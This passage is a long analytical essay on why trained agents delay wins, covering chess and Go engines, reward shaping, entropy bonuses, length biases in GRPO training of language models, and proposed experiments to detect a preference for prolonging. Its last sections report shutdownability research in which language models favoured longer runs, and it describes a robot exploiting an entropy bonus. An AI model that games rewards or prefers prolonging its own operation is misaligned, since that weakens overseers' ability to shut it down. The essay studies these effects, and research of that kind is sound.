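Some lost points are simply mistakes. The Alberta group tested KataGo on 120 endgame positions in which White wins by half a point with perfect play, so losing even one point would lose the game. An exact solver played White and won all 120 games. When KataGo played White with a small search, it won 109 and lost 11. In one of those losses, even a search of 200,000 positions didn't find the only winning move. If KataGo lost a point while fifty ahead, an observer couldn't tell from the move alone whether the program gave the point no value or missed a better move.

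## What else could make an agent delay a win?

Indifference is only one of several possible causes of a slow win. KataGo's lost endgames show that a program can also make a wasteful move because it missed a better one. Some of the other causes violate a condition of the indifference argument. For example, the agent may be more likely to win by one route than another, or it may be rewarded for each move. With the rest, the rewards are equal, but training gives the agent a tendency that the reward doesn't explain.

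### Waiting can make the win surer

An agent rewarded only for winning will choose a slow win over a quick one whenever the slow win is more likely, as in the earlier choice between a 97% chance in 10 moves and a 99% chance in 40. Chess players who are ahead do this when they exchange pieces, which leaves the opponent fewer ways to recover.

Waiting can also improve an agent's chance of winning against an opponent who makes more mistakes than it does. Suppose the agent has an attack that wins 70% of the time and otherwise loses. It could instead wait in a position where the opponent makes a losing mistake on 5% of moves and the agent on 1%. If the first such mistake decides the game, waiting wins about 83% of the time and takes about 17 moves on average. Against Stockfish, the agent would probably be the one making more mistakes, so it should attack.

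If slower moves are safer, the condition that the moves carry the same probability of winning doesn't hold. This probably isn't what happened in Brausch's rook ending. A bare king can't threaten the win, and no mistake by the defender could have made it more certain. Waiting could have looked useful only if Leela wrongly estimated that the slower moves were safer.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that reason in writing before answering. In the paper's setup, a problem needs K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. The language model can attempt a step, idle or stop, and it earns 1 if it has K successes when it stops. The main theorem is that no policy with a finite average length is optimal when the reward ignores length. The proof takes a policy that sometimes stops too early and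 changes it to continue until it has K successes.

But the improved policy in this proof does stop. A policy that attempts steps until it has K successes needs K/p attempts on average, or ten if K is 5 and p is 0.5. It always succeeds and its average length is finite, so the theorem is false as stated.

The theorem does hold for a language model that can't tell whether its attempts have worked. If one success is enough and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. This never reaches zero, so another attempt always helps a little and there is no best place to stop, as in Strauch's example of a reward that kept growing. But the gain soon becomes tiny. With p at 0.5, an eleventh attempt adds about 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success. A model that knows it has finished gains nothing by continuing, and stopping and idling are exactly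 tied.

Zhai and colleagues also measured how much reasoning was unnecessary. They took 1,880 correct responses from four models, cut the reasoning off after each step and made the model answer immediately. On average, 61% to 93% of the steps came after the model could already give the right answer. When GPT-4o mini read the shortened reasoning instead, the figure was 31% to 60%. These numbers probably overstate the waste, because they include every step after the first cut that produced a right answer, even if a later cut would have produced a wrong one. Some of the extra steps may have been useful checks, so the results fit caution as well as indifference.

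### The reward may pay for each step

Agents learn slowly from a reward that comes only at the end of a game, so designers often add small rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can accidentally reward delay. Suppose a chess program gets an extra 0.002 on every move while it is ahead in material. The designer wants to teach it to win pieces, but once it is ahead, 100 extra moves add 0.2 to its reward. If a win is worth 1 more than a draw, and the alternative to winning is a draw, the program would accept a fall of up to 20 percentage points in its chance of winning to get that 0.2. The indifference argument doesn't apply here because it assumes that moves carry no bonus of their own.

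Shaping doesn't have to work this way. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every position a score, Φ, and pays the agent only for changes in it:

bonus for a move = Φ(next position) − Φ(current position)

With no discount, the intermediate scores cancel when the bonuses are added up, leaving Φ(last position) − Φ(first position), so the number of moves doesn't affect the total. A program can collect the bonus once for winning a queen, but it earns nothing more by keeping the queen for another hundred moves.

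An earlier Generals.io program, zero v3, used potential-based shaping and won 71.9% of its games against an unshaped version. Straka and colleagues left shaping out of their final agent but tested it separately, with four runs for each reward. The shaped runs were 150 Elo points ahead after 24 hours and 90 points ahead after 48. Shaping sped up early learning, and a designer can get that benefit without rewarding the agent for prolonging its games.

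Language models are a clear case where the reward can increase with length. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges, and these networks can give longer answers higher scores. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescaled the reward to discourage length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while answers averaged 1,178 tokens, so the model didn't need longer answers to improve.

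### A bonus for randomness adds up

Some methods reward an agent for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. They measure variety by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available moves. Entropy is zero for a player who always makes the same move, about 0.69 nats (the usual unit) for one who chooses evenly between two moves, and about 1.1 nats for one who chooses evenly among three.

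In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, this bonus is part of the return. Without a discount,

return = z + α × (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T)

where z is the result, H₁ to H_T are the entropies at each step and α is the weight of the bonus. The sum grows with the length of the game. If α is 0.01 and the entropy is one nat per step, 50 extra steps add 0.01 × 1 × 50 = 0.5, half as much as a win. An agent that could win at once would earn more by playing on for 50 steps, even if this cut its chance of winning to 60% and it otherwise drew, because 0.6 + 0.5 is more than 1. A weight that looks negligible on each move can therefore outweigh the result of the game.

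Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, showed how an entropy bonus can keep an agent from finishing, using a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, receives a reward of −0.05 per step and can end the episode only by reaching the right end. At each step it picks a number between −1 and 1, and it moves right only if the number is at least 0.8. Picking numbers evenly over the whole range gives an entropy of about 0.7 nats. With a weight of 0.2, this adds a bonus of 0.14 per step, for a net gain of 0.09. Finishing would end this gain, and in their experiments the agent hardly ever learned to finish. When they removed the entropy from the return, the agent learned the task.

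They found the same effect in a simulated two-legged robot that earned up to 300 points for walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell. At one stage of training, the robot did the splits and stayed there until the time limit, collecting entropy bonuses. The penalty for falling also gave it a reason to stay still, so the bonus may not be the only cause. But with the same penalty, two versions of the method that removed or neutralized the bonus learned to walk sooner.

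An entropy bonus can also encourage the agent to finish too early, because entropy can be negative when actions are continuous, and the bonus then becomes a penalty.

The more common entropy term in PPO, the method used to train the Generals.io agent, doesn't reward delay. Straka and colleagues add an entropy term to the training loss, which each update tries to reduce, and leave the return as the game's result. The update makes the policy more varied in the positions it samples, but the agent doesn't accumulate a bonus by reaching more of them. Yu and colleagues call this an entropy cost, and call entropy added to the return an entropy reward.

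An entropy term in the loss might still lengthen games by making moves more random. In a won position where every advantage is close to zero, this term may be the strongest remaining influence on the policy, and it favours playing all moves equally often. Straka and colleagues' filter should reduce this influence because it removes most samples with near-zero advantage before computing any part of the loss. Any remaining delay would come from random play, since a longer game would still earn no extra reward.

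### The agent may not know how to finish

The indifference argument assumes that the agent will go on to win whichever of the tied moves it plays. That may be false if its training games rarely reached the end. Developers save computing time by letting the losing side resign, by stopping games at a length limit or by having a program judge the result. The agent then often reaches won positions in training but gets little practice at winning them, as happened when Braun's program trained without late endgame positions.

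Resignation is the easiest of these to control. Braun forces 20% of training games to continue however hopeless they look. Braun uses these games to estimate how often a resigning player would have saved the game, and the program can resign only if the estimated upper limit on that rate is 2.5% or less. The games also supply positions that resignation would otherwise remove. But the program still sees the last moves of only about a fifth of clearly lost games.

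The score given to an unfinished game can also affect whether an agent delays a win. AlphaZero and the Generals.io agent get 0 when a training game reaches the limit, so a winning player that fails to finish loses the whole reward. Braun replaces the missing result with an estimate from a search. If that estimate is 0.95 for the leader, the leader gets nearly as much credit as for a win, without delivering mate.

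The estimates also became more accurate as the program improved. Braun compared them with the results of games that he let run past the limit. Their average squared error was 0.444 at an earlier stage of training and 0.193 at a later one, when an estimate based on counting pieces had an error of 0.388. Accurate estimates are better training targets than a false draw, but they remove much of the penalty for not finishing.

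An agent may also delay a win because it hasn't learned to mate. Unlike an agent facing a true tie, it has some moves that don't lead to a win under its own play, so a move that brings mate closer raises its chance of winning. It already has a reason to finish but lacks the skill. A reward for speed might help it learn during training, but a small bonus added afterwards wouldn't give it that skill.

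### The training method can favour length

The rule that turns rewards into updates may depend on length even if the reward doesn't. The best evidence comes from language models that earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Responses grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that part of this growth came from a flaw in GRPO, the update rule used in training. Many people had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply.

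GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question. If half of them are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. GRPO divides this advantage by the answer's length and applies the result to every token. A wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore receives a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens receives 0.001. As a result, training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and short right answers get more reinforcement per token than long ones.

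Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They proposed a corrected version of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and compared the two on a small Qwen model. Responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising, so the flaw didn't cause all of the growth. But under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise slowed, and Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers. Dr. GRPO also removes a second adjustment, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

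*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias in PPO with a discount factor of 1. PPO spreads the final reward back over the tokens at a rate set by a parameter called λ. With λ at 0.95, the reward's influence shrinks by 5% with each step back from the end, so the whole answer receives about 20 times the final signal, however long it is. Common implementations then average this total over all the tokens, so a final signal of −0.5 becomes an average penalty of about 0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Training therefore tends to make wrong answers longer and, by the same arithmetic, right answers shorter.

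They tested this by training a model on four problems that it always got wrong. Its loss fell as its responses grew longer. That correlation is limited evidence, because dividing a fixed penalty by a greater length lowers the loss whatever made the response longer. The growth itself is more informative. Every answer received the same reward, so the model couldn't have learned that longer answers were more successful.

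Fatemi and colleagues dispute part of Liu and colleagues' explanation of GRPO, because a longer answer has more tokens to add up as well as a larger divisor, so its total penalty need not be smaller. They explain the same pattern differently. Penalizing a wrong answer makes the token that ended it less likely next time, so the model tends to keep writing, while reinforcing a right answer makes stopping there more likely.

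More recent work suggests that the size of the effect, and even its direction, depends on the set-up. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still describes long wrong answers as a fault of GRPO and recommends the Dr. GRPO correction. In a small test in *R²PO* (2026), right answers stayed at about 212 tokens over 100 steps of GRPO, and wrong ones grew only from 281 to 295. *Residual Advantage* (2026) reports a much larger gap in one training run, where right answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens and wrong ones rose to between 9,000 and 12,000. But the reward in that run penalized length only for right answers, so the training method can't be the only cause of the gap.

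Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, think that the bias usually matters little in GRPO because it affects right and wrong answers in opposite ways. They found a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that skips updates for answers whose probability has already changed too much. In practice, GSPO skips more wrong answers than right ones, so the pressure to shorten right answers dominates. With all other settings equal, one model's responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. When they added harder mathematics problems to the training, responses grew under GSPO too, apparently because the need for longer reasoning outweighed the bias. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports falling response lengths for two models trained on tasks with checkable answers.

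None of these biases lengthens correct answers, which are the closest equivalent of wins, but *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does. GRPO gives the same positive advantage to the reasoning that reaches a correct answer and to anything the model writes afterwards. If successful responses happen to contain slightly more needless checking than failed ones, training reinforces the checking, and the difference can grow.

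Wei and colleagues trained a Qwen model with GRPO and located the first point in each response where a program could extract the right answer. As accuracy rose, words associated with checking became more common both before and after that point. Among responses to the same question, the successful ones also repeated their answers more often. The researchers then used a method that cuts off the unnecessary part of a response and trains the model to prefer the shortened version. In three models, this reduced reasoning to an average of 72% to 78% of its original length and changed average accuracy by no more than about one percentage point.

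In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) found more unproductive self-reflection in wrong responses than in right ones of the same length. This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding, but Wei and colleagues counted repeated answers, while Lee, Dai and colleagues counted hedging, abandoned approaches and self-contradiction. A model could easily contradict itself more when it is wrong and repeat itself more when it is right.

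| Effect of training | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by answer length in GRPO | shorter | longer |
| PPO with λ below 1 | shorter | longer |
| Skipping more wrong answers in GSPO | shorter | little effect |
| Equal credit for text after the answer | longer | no direct effect |

If the first two effects carried over to games, they would make wins shorter and losses longer, but Leela is known for slow wins. Equal credit for everything in a successful attempt fits slow wins better, because aimless moves in a won game would share the credit for winning it.

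Even this match is imperfect, because GRPO has no separate value estimate for each stage of an answer. An agent that has one learns almost nothing from moves in positions it already rates as won. AlphaZero also trains its policy on visit counts and doesn't directly reinforce every move of a win. The language-model results show that a training method can create a tendency towards length when the reward is neutral about length, but not that chess programs acquired one this way.

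### A habit can outlast the reason for it

An agent might learn to delay where delay is rewarded and keep delaying where it isn't. The clearest example is Yu and colleagues' robot, which began doing the splits after about a million training steps, when the entropy bonus was worth collecting. By two million steps the bonus had become very small, but the robot was still doing the splits and needed more training to recover. Someone who looked only at the later reward would have found almost no incentive to delay.

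Length habits also carry over between tasks in language models. Fatemi and colleagues trained two models on eight mathematics problems that the models could sometimes solve. On a test of science and engineering questions, the smaller model's average answer fell from 2,597 tokens to 821. Wei and colleagues' shortening method also used only mathematics problems, but it cut one model's reasoning by about 30% on science questions and 17% on programming tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model rewarded for checkable answers gave chat replies of about 437 tokens, down from 668, though its mathematics answers stayed close to their original length. The models became briefer in all three studies, so these results show that length habits can spread, but not that delay does.

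An agent can also pick up a habit by imitation. One model that Zhai and colleagues measured had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. By their measure, 61% to 68% of the smaller model's reasoning steps were unnecessary, compared with 69% to 78% of DeepSeek-R1's. The smaller model could have learned to reason at length from those examples without ever being rewarded for it.

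Training can make delay more common even if delay doesn't cause success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a simple policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Each action has a score for some trait, and the rewards are the same in every version of the experiment. GRPO makes the trait more common in the policy when it happens to be more common among highly rewarded actions, and rarer when it is more common among poorly rewarded ones.

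A chess program could learn to delay in the same way. If quiet moves were more common in its early wins than in its losses, perhaps because they tend to occur when the king is safe, it might keep playing them even in positions where the king is never in danger.

### Which of these is a preference for prolonging?

A cautious agent chooses the surer win and would have no reason to favour the longer one if both were equally sure, so caution isn't a preference for prolonging the game. Neither is ignorance, because an agent that can't find the quick win isn't choosing the slow one over it.

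An agent that has learned to collect a reward for every step prefers longer games, and will give up some chance of winning to keep the game going. The same is true of an agent with an entropy bonus in its return, but only when longer games leave it free to vary its moves, because forced moves have no entropy and earn no bonus. An entropy term that appears only in the loss creates no preference for length.

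Biases in language-model training that lengthen only wrong answers don't create a preference for slow wins. Training that gives needless steps the same credit as useful ones could create one, and so could a habit carried over from a setting where delay was rewarded. But to count as a preference for slow wins, the habit would have to favour longer wins across many unrelated positions, even when the shorter win was slightly more certain, rather than just favour a particular move such as shuffling the rook.

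## How could one tell a settled tie from a preference for long games?

A program that keeps choosing the slower of two certain wins might prefer long games, or it might just favor rook moves that happen to be slow. To count as a preference for long games, its choice should stay the same across equivalent situations, such as the same position with the board turned around. The program should also still pick the longer win when doing so leaves it slightly worse off.

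It is debatable whether an agent must be willing to give up reward for long games before we can say it prefers them. A habit can be perfectly regular and still give way to the smallest incentive. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, would call such a habit a preference. On their definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. They point out that behavioural definitions are common in decision theory and that this one fits how we talk about people. If someone picks X every time, we say they prefer it, and if they pick it 60% of the time, we don't. The definition also suits people who use the program, since when delay loses no reward, a regular habit produces long games just as reliably as a stronger attachment would.

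The opposite answer goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. An agent may be indifferent between two options yet always pick the same one. Savage suggested adding a small sum of money to the other option. If every sum, however small, makes the agent switch, it was indifferent. Danan (2006) turned this suggestion into a theorem in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*. Under a few assumptions, including that an agent always chooses what it strictly prefers, observed choices determine its preferences even if it settles every tie the same way.

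A chess example supports Savage's view. Put White's king on a1, White's rook on b2 and Black's king on h8, all on one diagonal. Moving the rook to b5 and moving it to e2 are mirror images, so they lead to equivalent games. By Thornley and colleagues' definition, a program that always plays the rook to b5 prefers that move, even though the two options differ in nothing that matters. The dispute over slow wins is about whether a program will give anything up for a longer game, so I think a test of preference has to make the program give something up to get one. A habit of choosing longer games when nothing is lost by it is still worth measuring, but it is compatible with indifference.

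### The small-improvement test

Savage's trick resembles an argument that philosophers use to show that some options can't be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. If these judgments are right, the two careers can't be equal. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

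Some philosophers conclude from this that the careers are incomparable, while Chang thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others reply that "better" is vague here, or that we don't know enough about the two careers to rank them.

For testing a program, only the pattern of choices matters. Thornley and colleagues call an improved version of an option a sweetening. An indifferent agent prefers any sweetening of one option to the other. An agent with a preferential gap, the behavioural counterpart of incomparability, may still choose either option after a small sweetening. Applied to a fast and a slow win that are equally certain, this gives:

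| The agent | No bonus | Small bonus for the fast win | Small bonus for the slow win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent and varies its choice | either | fast | slow |
| Is indifferent but habitually picks the slow win | slow | fast | slow |
| Has a preferential gap | either | either | either |
| Prefers to prolong the game | slow | slow | slow |

Only the bonus for the fast win separates a costless habit from a preference.

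A program that gives each move one score and plays the highest can't have a true preferential gap, because any two scores are either equal or in some order. But errors in its scores can look like one. The earlier agent's two estimates each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a bonus of 0.001 for the faster win would barely change its choices, and someone who tried only that bonus might conclude that sweetening made no difference. The agent would choose the faster win 64% of the time with a bonus of 0.01, 86% with 0.03 and 96% with 0.05. A tester should therefore try a range of bonuses and look at how the choices change.

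### An experiment with king and rook against king

The ending of king and rook against king suits this test well. A tablebase gives the distance to mate after every move, and the strong network that Haque and colleagues tested never spoiled the win, so its fast and slow moves should be about equally safe. There are also plenty of positions to use, since *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) counts 175,168 legal ones with the rook's side to move, including rotations and reflections.

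The tester picks 1,000 positions and, in each, four winning moves with different distances to mate. In a position with a mate in nine, for example, the four moves might leave mates in 8, 9, 10 and 12. The program has to choose among these four, and the tester counts how often it picks the slowest.

The right baseline is a program that picks a winning move uniformly at random. Even without a preference for long games, it misses the fastest of the four moves about 750 times out of 1,000. Comparing a program with perfect play would therefore show a great deal of delay but not its cause. The random program picks the slowest move about 250 times, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 14. A count of 300 is more than three and a half standard deviations above that average. Chance alone would produce a count that high in only about one of 5,000 experiments, so it would need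 another explanation.

A smaller bias is harder to detect. If the program picked the slowest move 27% of the time, the expected count would be 270, which chance alone could easily produce. The tester would need about 4,200 positions for a bias of that size to be three standard deviations above chance.

The same method works without limiting the program to four moves. If s of a position's n winning moves are tied for slowest, the random program picks one of them with probability s/n. The expected count is the sum of s/n over all positions, and the variance is the sum of (s/n)(1 − s/n).

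These figures assume independent positions. If the tester instead takes 20 positions from each of 50 games, and the program's choices within a game have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large. The standard deviation is then about 30, so a count of 300 is no longer remarkable. Rotations of one position also shouldn't count as separate positions.

The tester also has to compare slow rook moves with fast rook moves, and slow king moves with fast king moves. Otherwise, if most of the slowest moves are rook moves, a program that tends to choose rook moves will score above 250 even if game length has no effect on its choices.

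Several of Leela's settings could spoil the result. The tester should switch off its tablebases and its bonus for shorter wins, and start every position with the fifty-move count at zero. Haque and colleagues ran their search on a single thread to make it repeatable, and turned off a feature that abandons unpromising moves early. Leela's network also takes the seven previous board positions as input. According to Lc0's list of settings, the engine can invent this history when a position has none, so the tester should handle history the same way throughout.

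This experiment is only a proposal. Haque and colleagues left both delayed wins and the consistency of Leela's decisions in symmetric positions to future work. The benchmark that evalon32 described in 2018 came close, but it counted the fastest moves, not the slowest. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* measures "strict progress", the share of positions in which a network's move shortens the distance to mate. This measures delay directly in the same ending, but a low score could come from random choice as easily as from a preference for long games.

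### Four checks on a surplus of slow moves

Suppose the count does come out at 300. That would show that this network leans towards slow moves in these positions, but not why. Four further checks would narrow down the cause:

| Check | Errors that vary between positions | A fixed habit | A preference for prolonging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate and mirror the board | the choice often changes | the choice changes if the habit depends on particular squares or directions | the slowest move in every orientation |
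| Retrain from other random starts | every network near 250 | some networks well above 250, others well below | every network above 250, if the training caused it |
| Search longer | near 250, then lower once the search finds mates | the surplus shrinks if the values favour the fast move | the surplus lasts at least until the search finds mates |
| Charge for each extra move | slow choices fall off gradually | the habit gives way, sooner with a longer search | slow choices survive a small charge |

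A rook ending with no pawns or castling rights has eight equivalent orientations, produced by rotating and mirroring the board. Most chess positions lack this symmetry. When *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used left-right reflections to test language models on chess, python-chess removed castling rights from 349 of the 500 pairs of positions, so those pairs were only approximately equivalent.

If a program's errors were independent across the eight orientations of a position, it would pick the slowest of four moves in all eight only once in 65,536 positions. Real errors are partly shared, so this would happen more often, but dozens of such positions in a sample of 1,000 would be hard to explain by errors that vary with orientation. They could still come from a habit that doesn't depend on direction, such as keeping the rook far from the enemy king. In these positions, the habit and a preference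 for long games would lead to the same moves, so the tester would need other positions where the habit leads to the quicker mate.

The tester should also look at each position separately, as well as averaging over orientations. A program that always moves its rook to the left will pick slow moves in some orientations and fast ones in others, and the average may come out at 25%. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models. If a model always picks the first option, swapping the order and averaging the results makes it look indifferent.

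Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran part of this check on Leela in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns, in which each side had the same four pieces. They then applied random rotations and reflections and recorded the largest difference in Leela's evaluation, using 400-node searches. On a scale from −1 to 1, the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. Differences of that size are large enough to settle a tie. But these positions had level material, and Leela's evaluations may vary less when one side is a rook up. The study also didn't measure how quickly the chosen moves won, so its results don't show whether Leela prefers long or short games.

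Swapping the colours is a much weaker check. Fluri and colleagues found differences above 0.05 in only 0.4% of positions when they swapped them, so a tester who used only this check would miss most of the inconsistency.

Retraining a network from different random weights should give it different accidental habits. Suppose these habits move the true rate of slow choices up or down by about five percentage points from one network to the next. The counts of slow choices would then spread around 250 with a standard deviation of about 52 instead of 14. If eight networks all leaned towards slow moves, this would probably not be an accident, since eight fair coins all land heads only once in 256 tries.

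Agreement among the networks would suggest that something in the training caused it, but not necessarily that the networks prefer long games. A training method that makes every network overrate quiet positions would produce the same agreement. One network could also acquire a preference for long games by accident, and the others wouldn't share it. Retraining is better evidence of where a disposition came from than of whether it is a preference.

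Retraining Leela would take millions of games, so training a small program only on rook endings is more realistic. Thornley and colleagues did something similar in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time to collect coins. They trained ten ordinary agents in each of several grids. In one grid, the agent could collect the only coin whether or not it pressed a button that made the run longer, and the agents consistently chose the shorter run. Agents in another grid, where a short run and a long run led to different coins of equal value, also consistently chose the shorter run.

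The discount factor was 0.9, so three extra steps before reaching a coin cut its value by 27%. Because the discount itself favoured short runs, this result should not be read as a learned preference for them. The same researchers also trained agents without a discount in a grid where one coin was worth 1 and the other anything from 0.01 to 100. Training many agents in that grid with both coins worth exactly 1 would take little compute and would show whether agents facing a true tie settle into fixed habits, and whether those habits favour long and short runs equally often.

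More search should reduce errors, though not always quickly. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many nodes, the number of inconsistent evaluations fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. So if a surplus of slow moves remains after a somewhat longer search, it could still be due to errors that the extra search didn't fix.

A very long search doesn't separate the explanations well either. Once it has found forced mates after both moves, it scores both as exactly 1, so errors and preferences in the value output no longer affect the choice. The prior then breaks the tie, and an old habit in the prior could still affect the result. Searches of intermediate length are more useful because they are long enough to weigh small differences in value but too short to reach mate. Nobody appears to have measured slow choices across that range. The dip in evalon32's benchmark shows only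 that the fastest move was chosen less often.

**Penalizing extra moves.** During the search, the tester subtracts a small penalty from each move's value, in proportion to its distance to mate. The tester should apply the penalty only while the program plays, because retraining the program could remove the disposition being measured. Leela's bonus for shorter wins is already a rough version of this test, but it relies on an estimate of the distance, while a tablebase would supply the true one.

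The tester then raises the charge until the program switches to the faster win. With two moves and the exploration constant of 1.5 used earlier, a habit in the priors gives way when the difference in charge reaches about 3 × (difference in priors) / √(number of visits). A bias of 0.02 in the value output gives way at 0.02, whatever the length of the search, as long as the search doesn't reach mate:

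| Visits | Priors of 0.6 and 0.4 | Priors of 0.99 and 0.01 | Slow win overvalued by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.030 | 0.147 | 0.020 |
| 1,600 | 0.015 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.020 |

Repeating the test at several search lengths would therefore show where in the program the disposition arises, but that alone wouldn't settle whether to call it a preference. A general lean towards slow moves in the priors would meet both criteria if it appeared across unrelated positions and persisted under a penalty for extra moves at the program's normal search length.

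The last column contains a harder ambiguity. If Leela's value output rates slow wins 0.02 too high everywhere, the program may prefer long games or may mistakenly believe that slow wins are safer. In either case, it would accept the same penalty in every orientation.

Positions with mate in one help rule out mistaken estimates as the explanation, because no such mistake can make another move look better than checkmate once the search has seen it. If a program still passed up mate in one across many different positions, despite a penalty for extra moves, the reason couldn't be that it overrated the slower win.

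### Tests of similar dispositions in AI systems

Recent work on language models has tried several of these ideas, though not in won games. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. The paper argues that many of the preferences it found, including one for leisure, aren't explained by the training objectives. If that's right, a trained system can develop a stable preference about length that nobody rewarded, as the rival explanation of slow wins requires, although the preference found here was for shorter tasks.

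An apparent preference may depend on how the options are presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asked 30 models to choose between short-term and long-term options, then swapped the order of the options, much as one might rotate the board to test a game-playing agent. For horizons of one to five years, several families of models changed their answer more than half the time, so they did not show a stable preference.

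*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested whether a preference survives a cost. Claude Opus 4 could visit four rooms with different content. The share of its choices that went to the room with its favourite content fell from 42% to 36% when entering that room cost ten times as much as entering the one with content it avoided, and to 33% when the favourite room instead paid a tenth of the reward. Some of the apparent preference remained despite the large difference in coins, although the authors accept that in some cases models may simply have been choosing between larger and smaller numbers.

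The closest existing test of a length preference comes from research on whether AI systems would resist being shut down. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to be neutral about how long they run by reducing the reward each time an agent repeated a length it had already chosen. Before this training, the language model Qwen3-8B chose the longer run with probability 0.995 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with probability 0.789. Afterwards, both probabilities were within about 0.01 of 0.5.

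In the paper's example, the longer run also leads to a more valuable coin, so a model that cared only about coins would choose it too. The two options therefore weren't tied in the chess experiment's sense, and the original figures, which look like a strong preference for long runs, could reflect a preference for more valuable coins.

A fuller write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds 500 new prompts in which the model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. For example, a short run might be worth 2 and a long run 10, each with a 50% chance, for an average of 6. Accepting lower scores might reduce these values to 1 and 9 but raise the chance of the long run to 90%, for an average of 8.2. Before the training, Qwen accepted the lower scores with a probability of 0.62 and Llama with a probability of 0.42. After the training, these probabilities fell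 to 0.30 and 0.23, averaged over five random seeds.

Paying always raised the average score, so the original models' willingness to pay is weak evidence that they valued length for its own sake. One control test is more relevant to the chess question because making a long run more likely lowered both the average score and the score at every length. A model that still did it would be giving up score for length alone. The trained Qwen model tended not to. When making a long run more likely did not lower the score at any length, the model was close to indifferent.

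The trained Llama model, by contrast, remained reluctant to make a long run more likely when doing so didn't lower its score, and even when it improved the score on every measure. The researchers intended the training to remove a disposition about length, but in this model it seems to have left a new one in the opposite direction.
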